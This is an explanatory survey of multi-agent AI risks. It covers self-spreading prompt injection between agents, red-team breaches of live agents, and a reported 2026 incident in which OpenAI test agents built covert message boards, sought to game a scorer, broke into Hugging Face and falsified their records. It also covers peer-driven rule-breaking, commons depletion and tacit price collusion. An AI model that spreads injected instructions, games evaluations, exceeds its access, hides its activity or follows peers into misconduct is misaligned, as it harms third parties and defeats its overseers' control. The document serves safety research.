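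An agent in this simulation recovers when newer images push the harmful one out of its album. Let *β* be the chance that an affected questioner passes the image on, and *γ* the chance that an affected agent loses it in a given round. Each agent asks the question in half of the rounds, so an affected agent passes the image to *β*/2 others per round and keeps it for 1/*γ* rounds, on average. The reproduction number is the product of the two, *β*/(2*γ*). Gu and colleagues prove that the spread dies out if *β* is no more than 2*γ*, and that otherwise the affected share of agents settles at 1 − 2*γ*/*β*. If *β* is 0.8 and *γ* is 0.1, the reproduction number is 4 and the share settles at three quarters. By the same equations, when every contact succeeds and no agent recovers, reaching a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than reaching a million. These agents were unusually easy to infect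 as a group because they all ran on one model, so an image that fooled one would probably fool the rest.

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested attacks that used only text. In the main experiment, a user gave an ordinary request to a chain of agents running on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. The first agent read an email, PDF or web page containing a hidden instruction, and the others summarised, edited or wrote up the result. Some hidden instructions copied themselves and others did not. When agents saw the full message history, self-copying attacks that delivered scams, harmful links or false content succeeded about 14% more often than non-copying ones on GPT-4o, and about three times as often on GPT-3.5. When agents saw only part of the history, self-copying attacks succeeded about 20% less often, but non-copying attacks rarely got past the second agent.

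The data-theft version is a confused deputy attack. The agent that read the document could not open the database, so the attack passed through it to an agent that could. That agent added private records to the message, and a third agent wrote code to send them out. When the chain was long and every agent saw the full history, the version without self-copying worked slightly better for data theft, probably because copying the instruction gave each agent another task it could get wrong.

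GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 at recognising an attack, but attacks on it succeeded more often overall. Attacks on GPT-3.5 frequently failed because the model garbled the attacker's instruction or did nothing. Once compromised, GPT-4o copied the instruction accurately and carried it out. A more capable model may therefore be harder to hijack but more useful to an attacker who succeeds.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated small towns in which agents met in random pairs. The attack reached every agent in about five turns in a town of 10, and in about 11 turns in a town of 50. Each agent recalled only its three highest-ranked memories, so the attack spread widely only when it also tricked the model that rated each memory's importance. Otherwise it died out after about three turns. The researchers started each outbreak by overwriting one agent's instructions directly, so the attack did not have to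 break into the first agent.

### Whether newer models resist better

*Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) repeated Cohen and colleagues' email worm attack on a newer open model, Falcon3, from December 2024, and found that it still worked. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes another demonstration worm, AgentHopper, which spread between AI coding assistants through shared code repositories.

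*AgentWorm* (2026) tested a self-spreading attack on OpenClaw, which then had more than 40,000 active installations. A single message could start the attack, which changed the victim's configuration to survive restarts and then sent itself to each new agent the victim encountered. The tests ran on a controlled testbed with five models. The attack also worked on a second framework, Hermes Agent, so it probably doesn't depend on a flaw specific to OpenClaw.

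*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reported that attacks using 14 ways of injecting instructions into a system of six agents succeeded 31.2% of the time. Adding four defences to the system's design cut the rate to 4.2%. If every success also passed the attack on, an agent would need only four contacts to push the reproduction number above 1 without the defences, and 24 with them.

An agent's security depends heavily on the model it runs on. In a security test of OpenClaw that The Decoder reported, 91% of injection attacks succeeded when the framework ran on Gemini 3 Pro. With that model, OpenClaw scored 2 out of 100 overall, compared with 4 on Codex 5.1 Max and 39 on Opus 4.5. Agents that use the same framework can therefore look identical from outside but differ widely in security.

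Newer models seem better at spotting crude attacks. In Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, agents running on GPT-5.2 and on Claude Sonnet and Opus mostly ignored test posts that used simple injection patterns or begged for attention. They responded much more to posts that told a story, ended with an open question or discussed how agents are configured. These tests used different attacks on different systems, so they don't measure a trend. They suggest that attackers now have to write more persuasively, and that many can still succeed. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

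### Moltbook: many attempts, few confirmed successes

Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in themed communities, as people do on Reddit. Many run on OpenClaw. The site left a large public record of agents reading text written by strangers.

The 506 injection attempts mentioned earlier come from Riegler and Gautam's *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), which covers 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from 28 to 31 January. The attempts made up 2.6% of the posts. One account wrote 60 such posts, 59 of them duplicates, asking agents to upvote its posts and follow an account. Riegler and Gautam call the manipulation techniques effective, but they counted messages and did not observe whether any agent obeyed.

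Other counts differ widely. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026) found injections in 10.07% of 137,014 items, down from 18.85% in an earlier, smaller sample. Keane attributes the difference to one prolific account. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) classed 1.48% of 228,684 posts as explicitly malicious, a category that includes scams and attempts to steal passwords. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) counted 15,915 attacks over nine days but labelled only 3.7% of them prompt injection. Most of the rest were commands for the site's programming interface or appeals to agents to break free of their safety rules. Riegler and Gautam included some interface commands in their injection count, so the counts differ partly because the definitions do.

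Zhang and colleagues also looked at how agents replied to attack posts. About 4.9% of the replies were compliant and 7.5% were defensive, while 17% treated the post as an interesting topic to discuss. A compliant reply does not prove that the agent did what the post asked, and the count misses any agent that obeyed without replying.

Zenity's researchers came closer to measuring success. They ran many accounts, posted varied stories containing a harmless link, and upvoted the posts from their own accounts. In less than a week, visits came from more than 1,000 unique internet addresses in over 70 countries. The researchers took each visit to mean that an agent had read a post and decided to follow the link. The posts therefore influenced strangers' agents, but opening a link is a small step and doesn't show that the same agents would have handed over passwords or money. Some agents also republished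 versions of the posts, which suggests that the posts spread further, but nobody measured how many more agents each copy reached, so there is no reproduction number.

There is little evidence of actual takeovers. In an earlier post, *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild*, Zenity Labs described attempts to make agents transfer cryptocurrency but had not verified that any succeeded. Some agents recognised the attack and warned others in the comments. A researcher at the security company Tenable saw injection attempts on the site but no sign that attackers were compromising large numbers of agents.

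Many of the attackers may also have been people. Li (2026) classified accounts by how regularly they posted, and judged 15.3% of active agents to be autonomous and 54.8% to be under human influence. A malicious post is equally dangerous to an agent whether a person or another agent wrote it. But if people wrote most of the malicious posts, we can learn little from the record about how often a hijacked agent goes on to attack others.

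Moltbook was a hub where one post could reach many agents. By default, agents checked in every 30 minutes and read the newest posts from a few communities with more than 100,000 subscribers each. Most other communities had at most about 1,300. 10a Labs recorded a spam campaign that peaked at roughly 5,000 posts in one minute. The site's operators also left a database exposed, and according to Zenity Labs, this let anyone take control of agents there. An attacker with that access would not have needed to persuade agents one at a time.

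### Researchers against six live agents

*Agents of Chaos* provides clearer evidence that attacks succeeded, because the researchers could see what the agents did. Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents with email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own virtual computers. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to break them and found at least ten significant security breaches. They were looking for vulnerabilities and did not try to estimate how often attacks succeed.

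Many breaches needed little technical skill. A researcher who did not own an agent named Ash told it that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and later the full text of nine messages. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number but forwarded the whole email that contained it. Both agents were confused deputies, meaning that they used their own access on behalf of people with no right to the information.

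In another test, a researcher changed their display name to that of Ash's owner. Ash noticed the trick in the channel where the two had already been talking, because the account number had not changed. But when the researcher opened a new private channel, Ash accepted the false identity, deleted its own memory and instruction files, and gave the researcher administrative access. A researcher later used the same impersonation to have Ash email its contacts a false accusation against a named person, and worried recipients were asking about it within minutes.

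The attack that most resembled a spreading takeover began when a researcher made a friendly proposal to write a constitution for the agents' chat server. The agent Ash saved in its memory a link to the document, which the researcher could still edit. The researcher later added "holidays" on which agents should behave in particular ways. When reminded of one, Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. It also removed people from the server after the researcher added them to a list of banned members. Ash then shared the link with another agent without being asked, which gave the attack a way to reach that agent too. The study records no other agent shutting down or adopting the rules, so Ash is the only agent confirmed to have been taken over.

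More direct attempts failed. A researcher asked an agent to publish a fake system announcement with hidden instructions for other agents to reveal their identities and spread a false alarm. The agent decoded the hidden text, described it as an attempt to steal data and refused. It refused more than 14 variations, including ones that put the instructions in an image or disguised them as official settings. This agent was given a suspicious message from the start, whereas Ash had helped to write its document before the harmful part was added.

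Agents sometimes protected one another too. When a researcher asked two of them, Doug and Mira, to move files, Doug refused and Mira complied. When they compared notes, Doug warned that the requests followed a pattern of manipulation, and Mira agreed to refuse them in future. Doug's argument was enough to change what Mira would do, without anyone injecting anything into Mira's instructions.

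## How agents draw one another into misconduct

Doug's warning made Mira more careful, but agents can also make one another less careful, even without an attacker. Suppose the manufacturer runs 100 purchasing agents, each of which may buy only from approved suppliers. One has to find a pump that no approved supplier stocks. While searching the company's shared files, it finds a note in which another agent with the same problem explains how to add a supplier to the approved list. The note gives it a method and evidence that a peer has already used it. If the agent does the same, it is still working on the job its operator gave it, but it has gone beyond the operator's limits and is no longer faithful.

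Shared notes can spread one agent's discovery to all the others. If each of the 100 agents has a 2% chance of working out the trick alone, about two will do so, and the rest will have to report that they could not buy the pump. But there is an 87% chance that at least one agent works it out, and if they all read the same notes, all 100 will then have it.

Whether agents use a trick that breaks a rule may depend on what they see others do. Suppose that, out of 100 agents, 20 would use the trick unprompted, 70 would use it only after seeing at least 15 others do so, and 10 never would. Ninety end up breaking the rule. If only 14 had been willing to go first, only those 14 would have broken it. A company that tested its agents one at a time would measure rates of 20% in the first case and 14% in the second, and would probably treat the two results as similar.

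### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, which evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and one from the safety group Redwood Research wrote it after six days at OpenAI's offices.

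OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden string of data as proof. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own isolated computing environment. It left off some of the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to measure what the models could do. About 95% of the agents in the incident ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, among other things. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

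Many of the tasks were impossible. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI states in its technical report that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

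The agents all got software from the same package store, where users could see one another's activity. Agents stuck on impossible tasks searched the store for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents and worked out that they could leave messages there. Late on 8 July, one of them posted on what became the main message board, asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

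OpenAI had already erased one such board. Agents had been leaving each other notes during training since May, when one asked whether any other agent had a data file it could not reach. On 27 June, staff following up a security alert found agents using the store as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. A week later, the agents' traffic knocked the store offline. OpenAI replaced it, erasing the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. New agents were communicating through the replacement by the following afternoon. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

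Work on the new board soon became organised. The agent that posted the first request passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newcomer then sent out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that took them on often handed parts to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the newcomer. Agents also adopted terms such as "hold" and "veto" to avoid disrupting one another's work. After one agent accidentally posted as another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

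Within hours, the agents had found how to produce the correct answer to any task. They did not submit the answers because they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they got them. OpenAI was running no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the correct answer. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for deceptive ways to pass the check they expected. This was a correlated failure of the kind described earlier, on a much larger scale.

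The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this effort. Over three days, the agents broke into parts of its production systems and copied private data. Some also falsified records of their own actions.

At first, only about 20% of the agents on the board took part in the attack. Participation rose rapidly on the morning of 11 July, after an agent confirmed a breakthrough. METR identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, and over 90% of them joined, though some may have taken part only briefly. About 700 agents joined in all, so roughly 200 must have come to the board later, and they tended to join the attack very soon after they arrived.

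Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including every main coordinator of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until 20 July.

### Why agents joined

METR had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their reasoning logs for joining the attack. All 100 had joined during the busiest hour, and each could have several reasons.

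| Reason in the agent's log | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or private records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

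Most of these reasons concern the agent's own task. Only a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment and about a fifth mentioned helping others, so those two reasons seem to have mattered less than the prospect of learning something useful. The board may have influenced agents mainly by showing them an option that few would have found alone.

However, the table records what agents wrote, and an agent that joined because most others had could still have written about the scorer. METR found that many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help them. The investigators also had no time to check the coding in detail. The rise from 20% to over 90% doesn't show why agents joined either. The breakthrough made success more likely just as the number of participants was growing, so either change could have drawn agents in.

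In some logs, agents explicitly used their peers' behaviour to justify their own. One agent accepted that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Other agents treated the board as an authority that could give permission. One noted that nobody had posted a "hold" on a set of cloud credentials, and concluded that it was free to find out what they gave access to. Another proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came. An agent that treats silence as consent will nearly always get permission when it asks the group.

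OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool, and one researcher suggested to METR that this training could explain why the agents accepted assignments from strangers on the board. Agents also often shared findings that didn't help with their own tasks, and METR noticed none that used the work of others without contributing.

#### Pressure to take risks for the group

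The strongest pressure METR describes concerned experiments on the scoring system, not the attack on Hugging Face. Some of these experiments were likely to make an agent fail its own task, so the main coordinator appointed recruiters to look for agents with little computing budget left. The recruiters also approached agents that had already seen an improperly obtained answer. Agents on the board called such agents "poisoned" because they expected the imaginary check to fail them whatever they did.

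One agent, KAM1196A, promised to run an experiment of this sort and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told KAM1196A that it was poisoned and so had nothing to lose, that the result could "save hundreds", and that it should honour its commitment. In its log, KAM1196A weighed its remaining budget against fairness to the others and decided to go ahead, though METR could not confirm that it did. A different agent concluded "Sacrifice rational" when others urged it to end its run for the sake of an experiment, even though it still had a very large budget.

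These arguments depended on the false belief about the scorer. A poisoned agent could still have passed by submitting the answer it had seen, so any agent that abandoned its task because of these arguments missed a pass it could have had.

### Rare refusals and no alerts

Agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task. In the transcripts it checked for this, METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the test. But the agents' doubts about their actions seldom changed what they did. One agent described the activity as malicious and did not take part. Another cited "huge ethical risks" and would not delete or reboot Hugging Face's machines, but kept using the access it had gained.

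The group sometimes restrained its members. One agent, which had come across someone else's email credentials, considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), and the first agent dropped it. The vetoing agent had the same name as the one whose discoveries had made the Hugging Face break-in possible. It apparently objected to deceiving a person but not to breaking into a company's servers.

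No agent alerted a human. METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered doing so. Some decided that reporting was not their task. Others saw no way to reach anyone outside, and did not look for one. A few instead raised their concerns on the board, where the only readers were other agents. One that had found a private key in some logs posted an urgent call for containment.

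Refusing to join an attack like this does much less to stop it than alerting someone. The agent that stayed out reduced the number of attackers by one, while a single message to the right person might have ended the attack. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a one in 1,000 chance of alerting someone, the chance of at least one alert would have been about 70%. But nearly all of them ran on one model, so, as with the reviewing agents discussed earlier, the real chance would be lower.

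### How OpenAI explains the incident

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that keep working for a very long time, and messages from other agents that led agents away from their goal. It found that agents allowed to reason more were more likely to end up on the board.

OpenAI's review of its training records suggests that agents were already using improvised channels before the incident. The company believes that they first learned that collaboration was useful from the official tool, then began collaborating where no tool was available. Training sometimes rewarded this behaviour. During one training run that contributed to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, increased sharply. Agents also tried to probe the surrounding computer systems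 more often.

These findings fit poorly with OpenAI's description of the incident as an "outlier scenario". Although its scale was unusual, agents had been leaving notes for one another for two months, including on tasks unrelated to hacking, and METR mentions reports of similar boards among other companies' agents.

The two investigations also disagree about the agents' goals. OpenAI describes agents that were trying to steal the solutions to their tasks. METR concludes that most were trying to learn how the scorer worked, partly because many were already sure that their tasks had no solution. The two accounts differ partly in emphasis, since 89 of the 100 agents in METR's sample also mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts. But if METR is right, blocking access to the answers would have removed only part of the reason for the attack.

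### What the case can and cannot support

These agents were unusually well placed to cooperate. Nearly all ran on the same model, had the same kind of task and could benefit from the same general method of cheating. They immediately understood very terse messages, which METR thinks may be because they had so much in common. The manufacturer's agent and the supplier's agent have less in common, and one can gain at the other's expense.

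We also can't infer from the figure of over 90% how often an ordinary agent would join other agents in misconduct, because METR studied only agents that had used the board. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 that used the board were probably no more than 6% of the total. Most had reached it while looking for a way to cheat, and the 533 had then spent at least four hours among others doing the same.

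In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses as safeguards in its products could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. But a company could still recreate several of the incident's other conditions without noticing. For example, it might run hundreds of copies of one model on similar jobs, some of them impossible, with a shared store that every copy can write to.

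#### Limits of the investigation

OpenAI limited METR to examining the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. The two organisations agreed on seven questions, which did not include how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not run the main model themselves.

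They also relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of words or word fragments. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that one researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation". The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had itself taken part in the attack. It made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR could not rule out that it had been deliberately misleading.

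Critics object that an investigation is hardly independent when the company being investigated chooses the period, supplies the data and can remove any non-public information from the published text. They add that investigators who hope for access to the next incident have a reason to be lenient with this one. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. The investigators acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing they considered important, except where the text indicates it.

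OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which turned out to contain only around 30% of the relevant activity. After METR pointed out the gap, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a set that covered over 90%. The investigators learned only then that agents had succeeded in falsifying some of their records, which was one of the investigation's main findings.

### Well-behaved models among badly behaved ones

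The incident doesn't show how similar agents would have behaved without misbehaving peers. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the company Emergence AI, made a comparison of this kind in a simulated town. The researchers ran five copies of the town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. In four of the towns, all the agents ran on a single model, which was different for each town. The agents in the fifth town ran on a mixture of those four models.

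Every town had the same roles, starting resources and set of more than 120 software tools. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the software allowed agents to steal, punch and burn down buildings. Agents could propose new laws and vote on them, and they died if they ran out of energy or the others voted to remove them. The researchers counted every successful punch, theft and arson as a crime, and DigiconAsia reported the totals.

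| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |

The mixed town had 352 crimes, more than three of the uniform towns but about half as many as the Gemini town. This total is weak evidence about whether the agents influenced one another. If the mixed town had used the four models equally, and each agent had offended as often as it did among copies of itself, there would have been about 217 crimes. The actual total was 62% higher, but the expected total depends heavily on how many agents ran on Gemini. Five Gemini agents offending at the rate seen in the Gemini town would commit about 340 crimes, so a town with that many could come close to 352 without any agent influencing another.

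Comparing the same model in the two settings is better. Akkil and colleagues found that agents behaved differently in the mixed town than among copies of themselves, and concluded that an agent's alignment depends partly on the population around it. Akkil told the magazine Shaastra that actions, including crimes, spread from one agent to the next, and that an agent that is hugged, for example, tends to hug others within the hour. According to the magazine, this explains why the Claude agents, which had been honest among themselves, behaved differently in the mixed town.

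Imitation is only one possible explanation. A Claude agent in the mixed town could have its resources stolen, which never happened in the all-Claude town. If it then broke a rule, it might have been copying its neighbours, retaliating or trying to survive. Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour may have reached saturation, or that the agents had begun to restrain one another. Deaths could also explain the levelling off, since seven of the ten agents were gone by the end.

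The sample is also small. With ten agents and four models, the mixed town could contain only a few copies of most models. Emergence AI ran each town several times and found that the general pattern held, but the published figures come from one representative run per town. Emergence AI tested only one mixture of models, so the experiment doesn't show how many badly behaved agents it takes to change the others.

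Emergence AI later ran eight simulations of how leading models handle cybersecurity threats. *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) reported that the agents could easily team up to get around safety restrictions. That result agrees with the OpenAI incident, but it does not separate the influence of peers from what each model would have done alone. To measure peer influence, researchers could add one rule-breaking agent to a town of otherwise identical agents and compare many runs with and without it. Akkil and colleagues designed their platform to support such an agent, but did not include one in their five-town study.

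## How agents serving rival operators cause harm that no one ordered

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone beyond their operator's limits. Agents can also do serious harm while following their instructions, when their operators' interests conflict. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions a real case involving web crawlers, the programs that AI companies use to collect training data. Crawlers competing to download from small code-hosting sites sent so much traffic that some of the sites went down. No company had asked for that, and none of them could download from a site that was down. Reid and colleagues observe that when a failure comes from misaligned incentives between organisations, no single organisation's controls can address it.

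### A shared stock that two agents can ruin

Suppose ten fishing companies each use an agent to decide how much to catch from the same lake. The lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each season doubles, up to that limit. If every agent takes 5 tonnes, 50 remain and the stock returns to 100, so the companies can continue indefinitely.

Now suppose two of the agents take 10 tonnes each, perhaps because their operators told them to increase the catch. The total rises from 50 tonnes to 60.

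| Season | Stock at the start | Catch | Left to breed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 wanted, 40 available | 0 |

The lake can supply 50 tonnes a season and the two take 20, so the other eight can save it only by limiting their catch to 30 tonnes, or 3.75 tonnes each. The two then go on catching 10 tonnes each a season because the others have given up a quarter of their catch.

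The longer the eight wait to reduce their catch, the more they have to reduce it. If they react after one season, when the stock is 80, they can take only 2.5 tonnes each without shrinking it further. After two seasons the stock is 40, and the two agents take all 20 tonnes that could be caught without shrinking it, so the eight would have to stop fishing altogether to keep it at 40.

The eight also have more reason to overfish each time one of them starts. If a third agent takes 10 tonnes, the remaining seven can have only 2.86 tonnes each. If a fourth does, the remaining six can have only 1.67 tonnes each, and if a fifth does, nothing is left for the other five.

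An operator can profit from overfishing even if the lake collapses. If the agents divide the last 40 tonnes in proportion to what each tried to catch, the two that overfish catch 26.7 tonnes each over the three seasons, and the others catch 13.3 each. If every agent had kept to 5 tonnes a season, each would have needed six seasons to catch more than 26.7 tonnes. An operator that plans to leave the business before the sixth season ends has no financial reason to protect the lake.

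### How language-model agents manage a shared stock

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) put language-model agents in almost the same position. In their simulation, GovSim, five agents shared a lake that held 100 tonnes of fish, and the stock doubled each month. The agents chose their catches privately, then saw what everyone had taken and could discuss it. Two other versions kept the same arithmetic but replaced the fish, one with grazing land and the other with clean river water.

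Most of the 15 models exhausted the resource within a month or two. The best, GPT-4o, preserved it for the full 12 months in 53% of runs. The failures seem to have come largely from poor foresight. When the researchers asked models individually how much to take, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Reminding the agents that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount made it last four months longer on average. Agents that could not talk to each other overused the resource by about a fifth more than those that could.

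The researchers also let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months before adding a fifth, which they told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. In one surviving run, the original four persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

Those models are now old, and newer ones are much better at restraint. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du et al., 2025) found that groups of four GPT-5-mini agents preserved the resource in every GovSim run. But when the researchers scripted one of the four to be uncooperative, the resource survived in 20% of runs. The scripted agent used tactics such as greed, lying or threats, and a separate program planned its moves, favouring plans that would be hard to detect. The result shows what a determined saboteur can do to a cooperative group, but not how often an ordinary agent would behave like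 that.

Cooperation among newer models also depends on equal power. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested 11 models in groups of four that shared a renewable pool of money. With equal powers, most models kept the pool going for all 12 rounds. Borah then made one agent a "king", which moved last and could take everything the others had left. GPT-5's survival rate fell from 100% to zero, and the average survival rate across the 11 models fell by 73%. When the king could also lie to the others about the size of the pool, the drop was 87%.

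Many of these kings did badly even by selfish standards. Agents earned a third of whatever they took, plus a quarter of whatever stayed in the pool each round. A king that emptied the $120 pool in the first round could earn at most $40, whereas GPT-5 agents with equal powers earned about $230 each over the whole game. GPT-4o-mini kings ended the game in the first round every time. In a separate test, the models that Borah examined recognised at least 92% of the time that restraint earned more over several rounds, so knowing the better strategy was evidently not enough to make an agent follow it. Agents in this game could not talk to each other, so the others could not raise objections with the king.

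### Bargaining with a dishonest or stronger agent

Agents that share a lake can see how much fish is left, but in a negotiation each side knows things the other cannot check. In the pump purchase, each agent can gain by misstating the worst price its operator would accept. False claims about the goods do wider damage because they also hurt honest sellers.

Suppose a pump that arrives on time is worth $45 to the manufacturer, and one that arrives late is worth $30. Every supplier's agent promises to deliver on time, but half of the promises are false. The average pump is worth $37.50, so the manufacturer should refuse to pay the $38 that an honest supplier needs. The honest suppliers leave, and the remaining promises become even less reliable. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the slang for a bad used car. With these prices, honest suppliers start to leave once about 47% of the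 promises are false.

The extent of this harm depends on whether buyers' agents can recognise a lie. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Microsoft researchers, tested this in a simulated market. Customers' agents searched for a restaurant or contractor, questioned the businesses' agents and paid for an order. Some businesses advertised awards they had never won, invented reviews or spread fear about their rivals. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, sent more money to businesses with fake awards and reviews. A dishonest seller would therefore profit mainly from customers with weaker agents.

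All the models also favored the offer that arrived first. When several offers came one after another, customers' agents chose the first between 60% and 100% of the time and the third hardly ever. With no bias, each of three equally good offers would win a third of the orders. A supplier's agent that checks the stock list before quoting may therefore lose to one that guesses and answers immediately, which gives sellers a reason to be careless. Competition among sellers did not correct this. Raising the number of search results from three to 100 made matters worse, reducing customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

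An agent can also lose out to a stronger one that never lies. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play four classic games against one another, with instructions to maximise their own points. In one version, the agents could propose and vote on contracts that transferred points between players. Payoffs were scaled so that everyone acting selfishly gave 0 and everyone cooperating gave 1. Gemini 3 Flash, running without extra reasoning, averaged 1.14, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Contracts could only move points around, so an average above 1 had to come at the other players' expense. The paper describes Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games.

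An operator may never notice such a loss. If the supplier's agent bargains better and gets $44 per pump instead of $41.50, the manufacturer pays $1,250 more for 500 pumps, but its records show a successful purchase within its limit.

### High prices without an agreement

Sellers' agents can also keep prices high without exchanging messages, which economists call tacit collusion. Suppose two suppliers each pay $38 to make a pump, and customers buy 500 a month from whichever is cheaper, or half from each if the prices are equal. At $45, each supplier earns $1,750 a month. If one cuts its price to $44, it wins all the orders and earns $3,000. But if its rival responds and both prices fall to $39, each earns only $250 a month. The supplier that cut its price gains $1,250 once and loses $1,500 in every later month, so an agent told to maximise long-run profit has good reason to stay at $45.

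In 2020 Calvano and colleagues showed that simple pricing programs could learn to collude by trial and error. The programs used Q-learning, a method that gradually estimates which action yields the most reward in each situation. They learned to answer a price cut with low prices of their own, then ease off over several rounds. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) explain in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that it remained unclear whether this would matter in practice, because such programs need long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit them.

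A study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024) provides evidence of a similar effect in a real market. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), pricing algorithms in that study raised profit margins only where all the local competitors had adopted them. If the algorithms had simply been better at judging demand, a station should have gained from being the first to use one.

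Language models need no special training to set prices. Fish and colleagues ran pairs of GPT-4 agents as competing sellers for 300 rounds. Each agent received both sellers' past prices and instructions to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a program, and the agents could not communicate. They still settled on prices above the competitive level.

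Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect. When the instructions repeated that profit was important, the sellers earned nearly as much as a single company that owned both would have. When the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. The researchers also restarted some runs from an earlier point, replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set higher prices, which suggests that concern about price wars was part of the cause of the high prices. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

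Keppo and colleagues tested how well this collusion survives when the sellers differ, using agents that ran on the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two that maximise long-run profit | 22% |
| One that looks far ahead and one that does not | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to data on past prices | 7% |
| Three that maximise long-run profit | 36% |
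| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |

The pump example shows why collusion should be harder with more sellers. Five suppliers charging $45 would each earn only $700 a month, while undercutting the others would still bring in $3,000. The rise with three sellers doesn't fit this pattern, although they took longer to settle on a price than two did. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one did not help customers either. Prices stayed 21% above the competitive level, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following.

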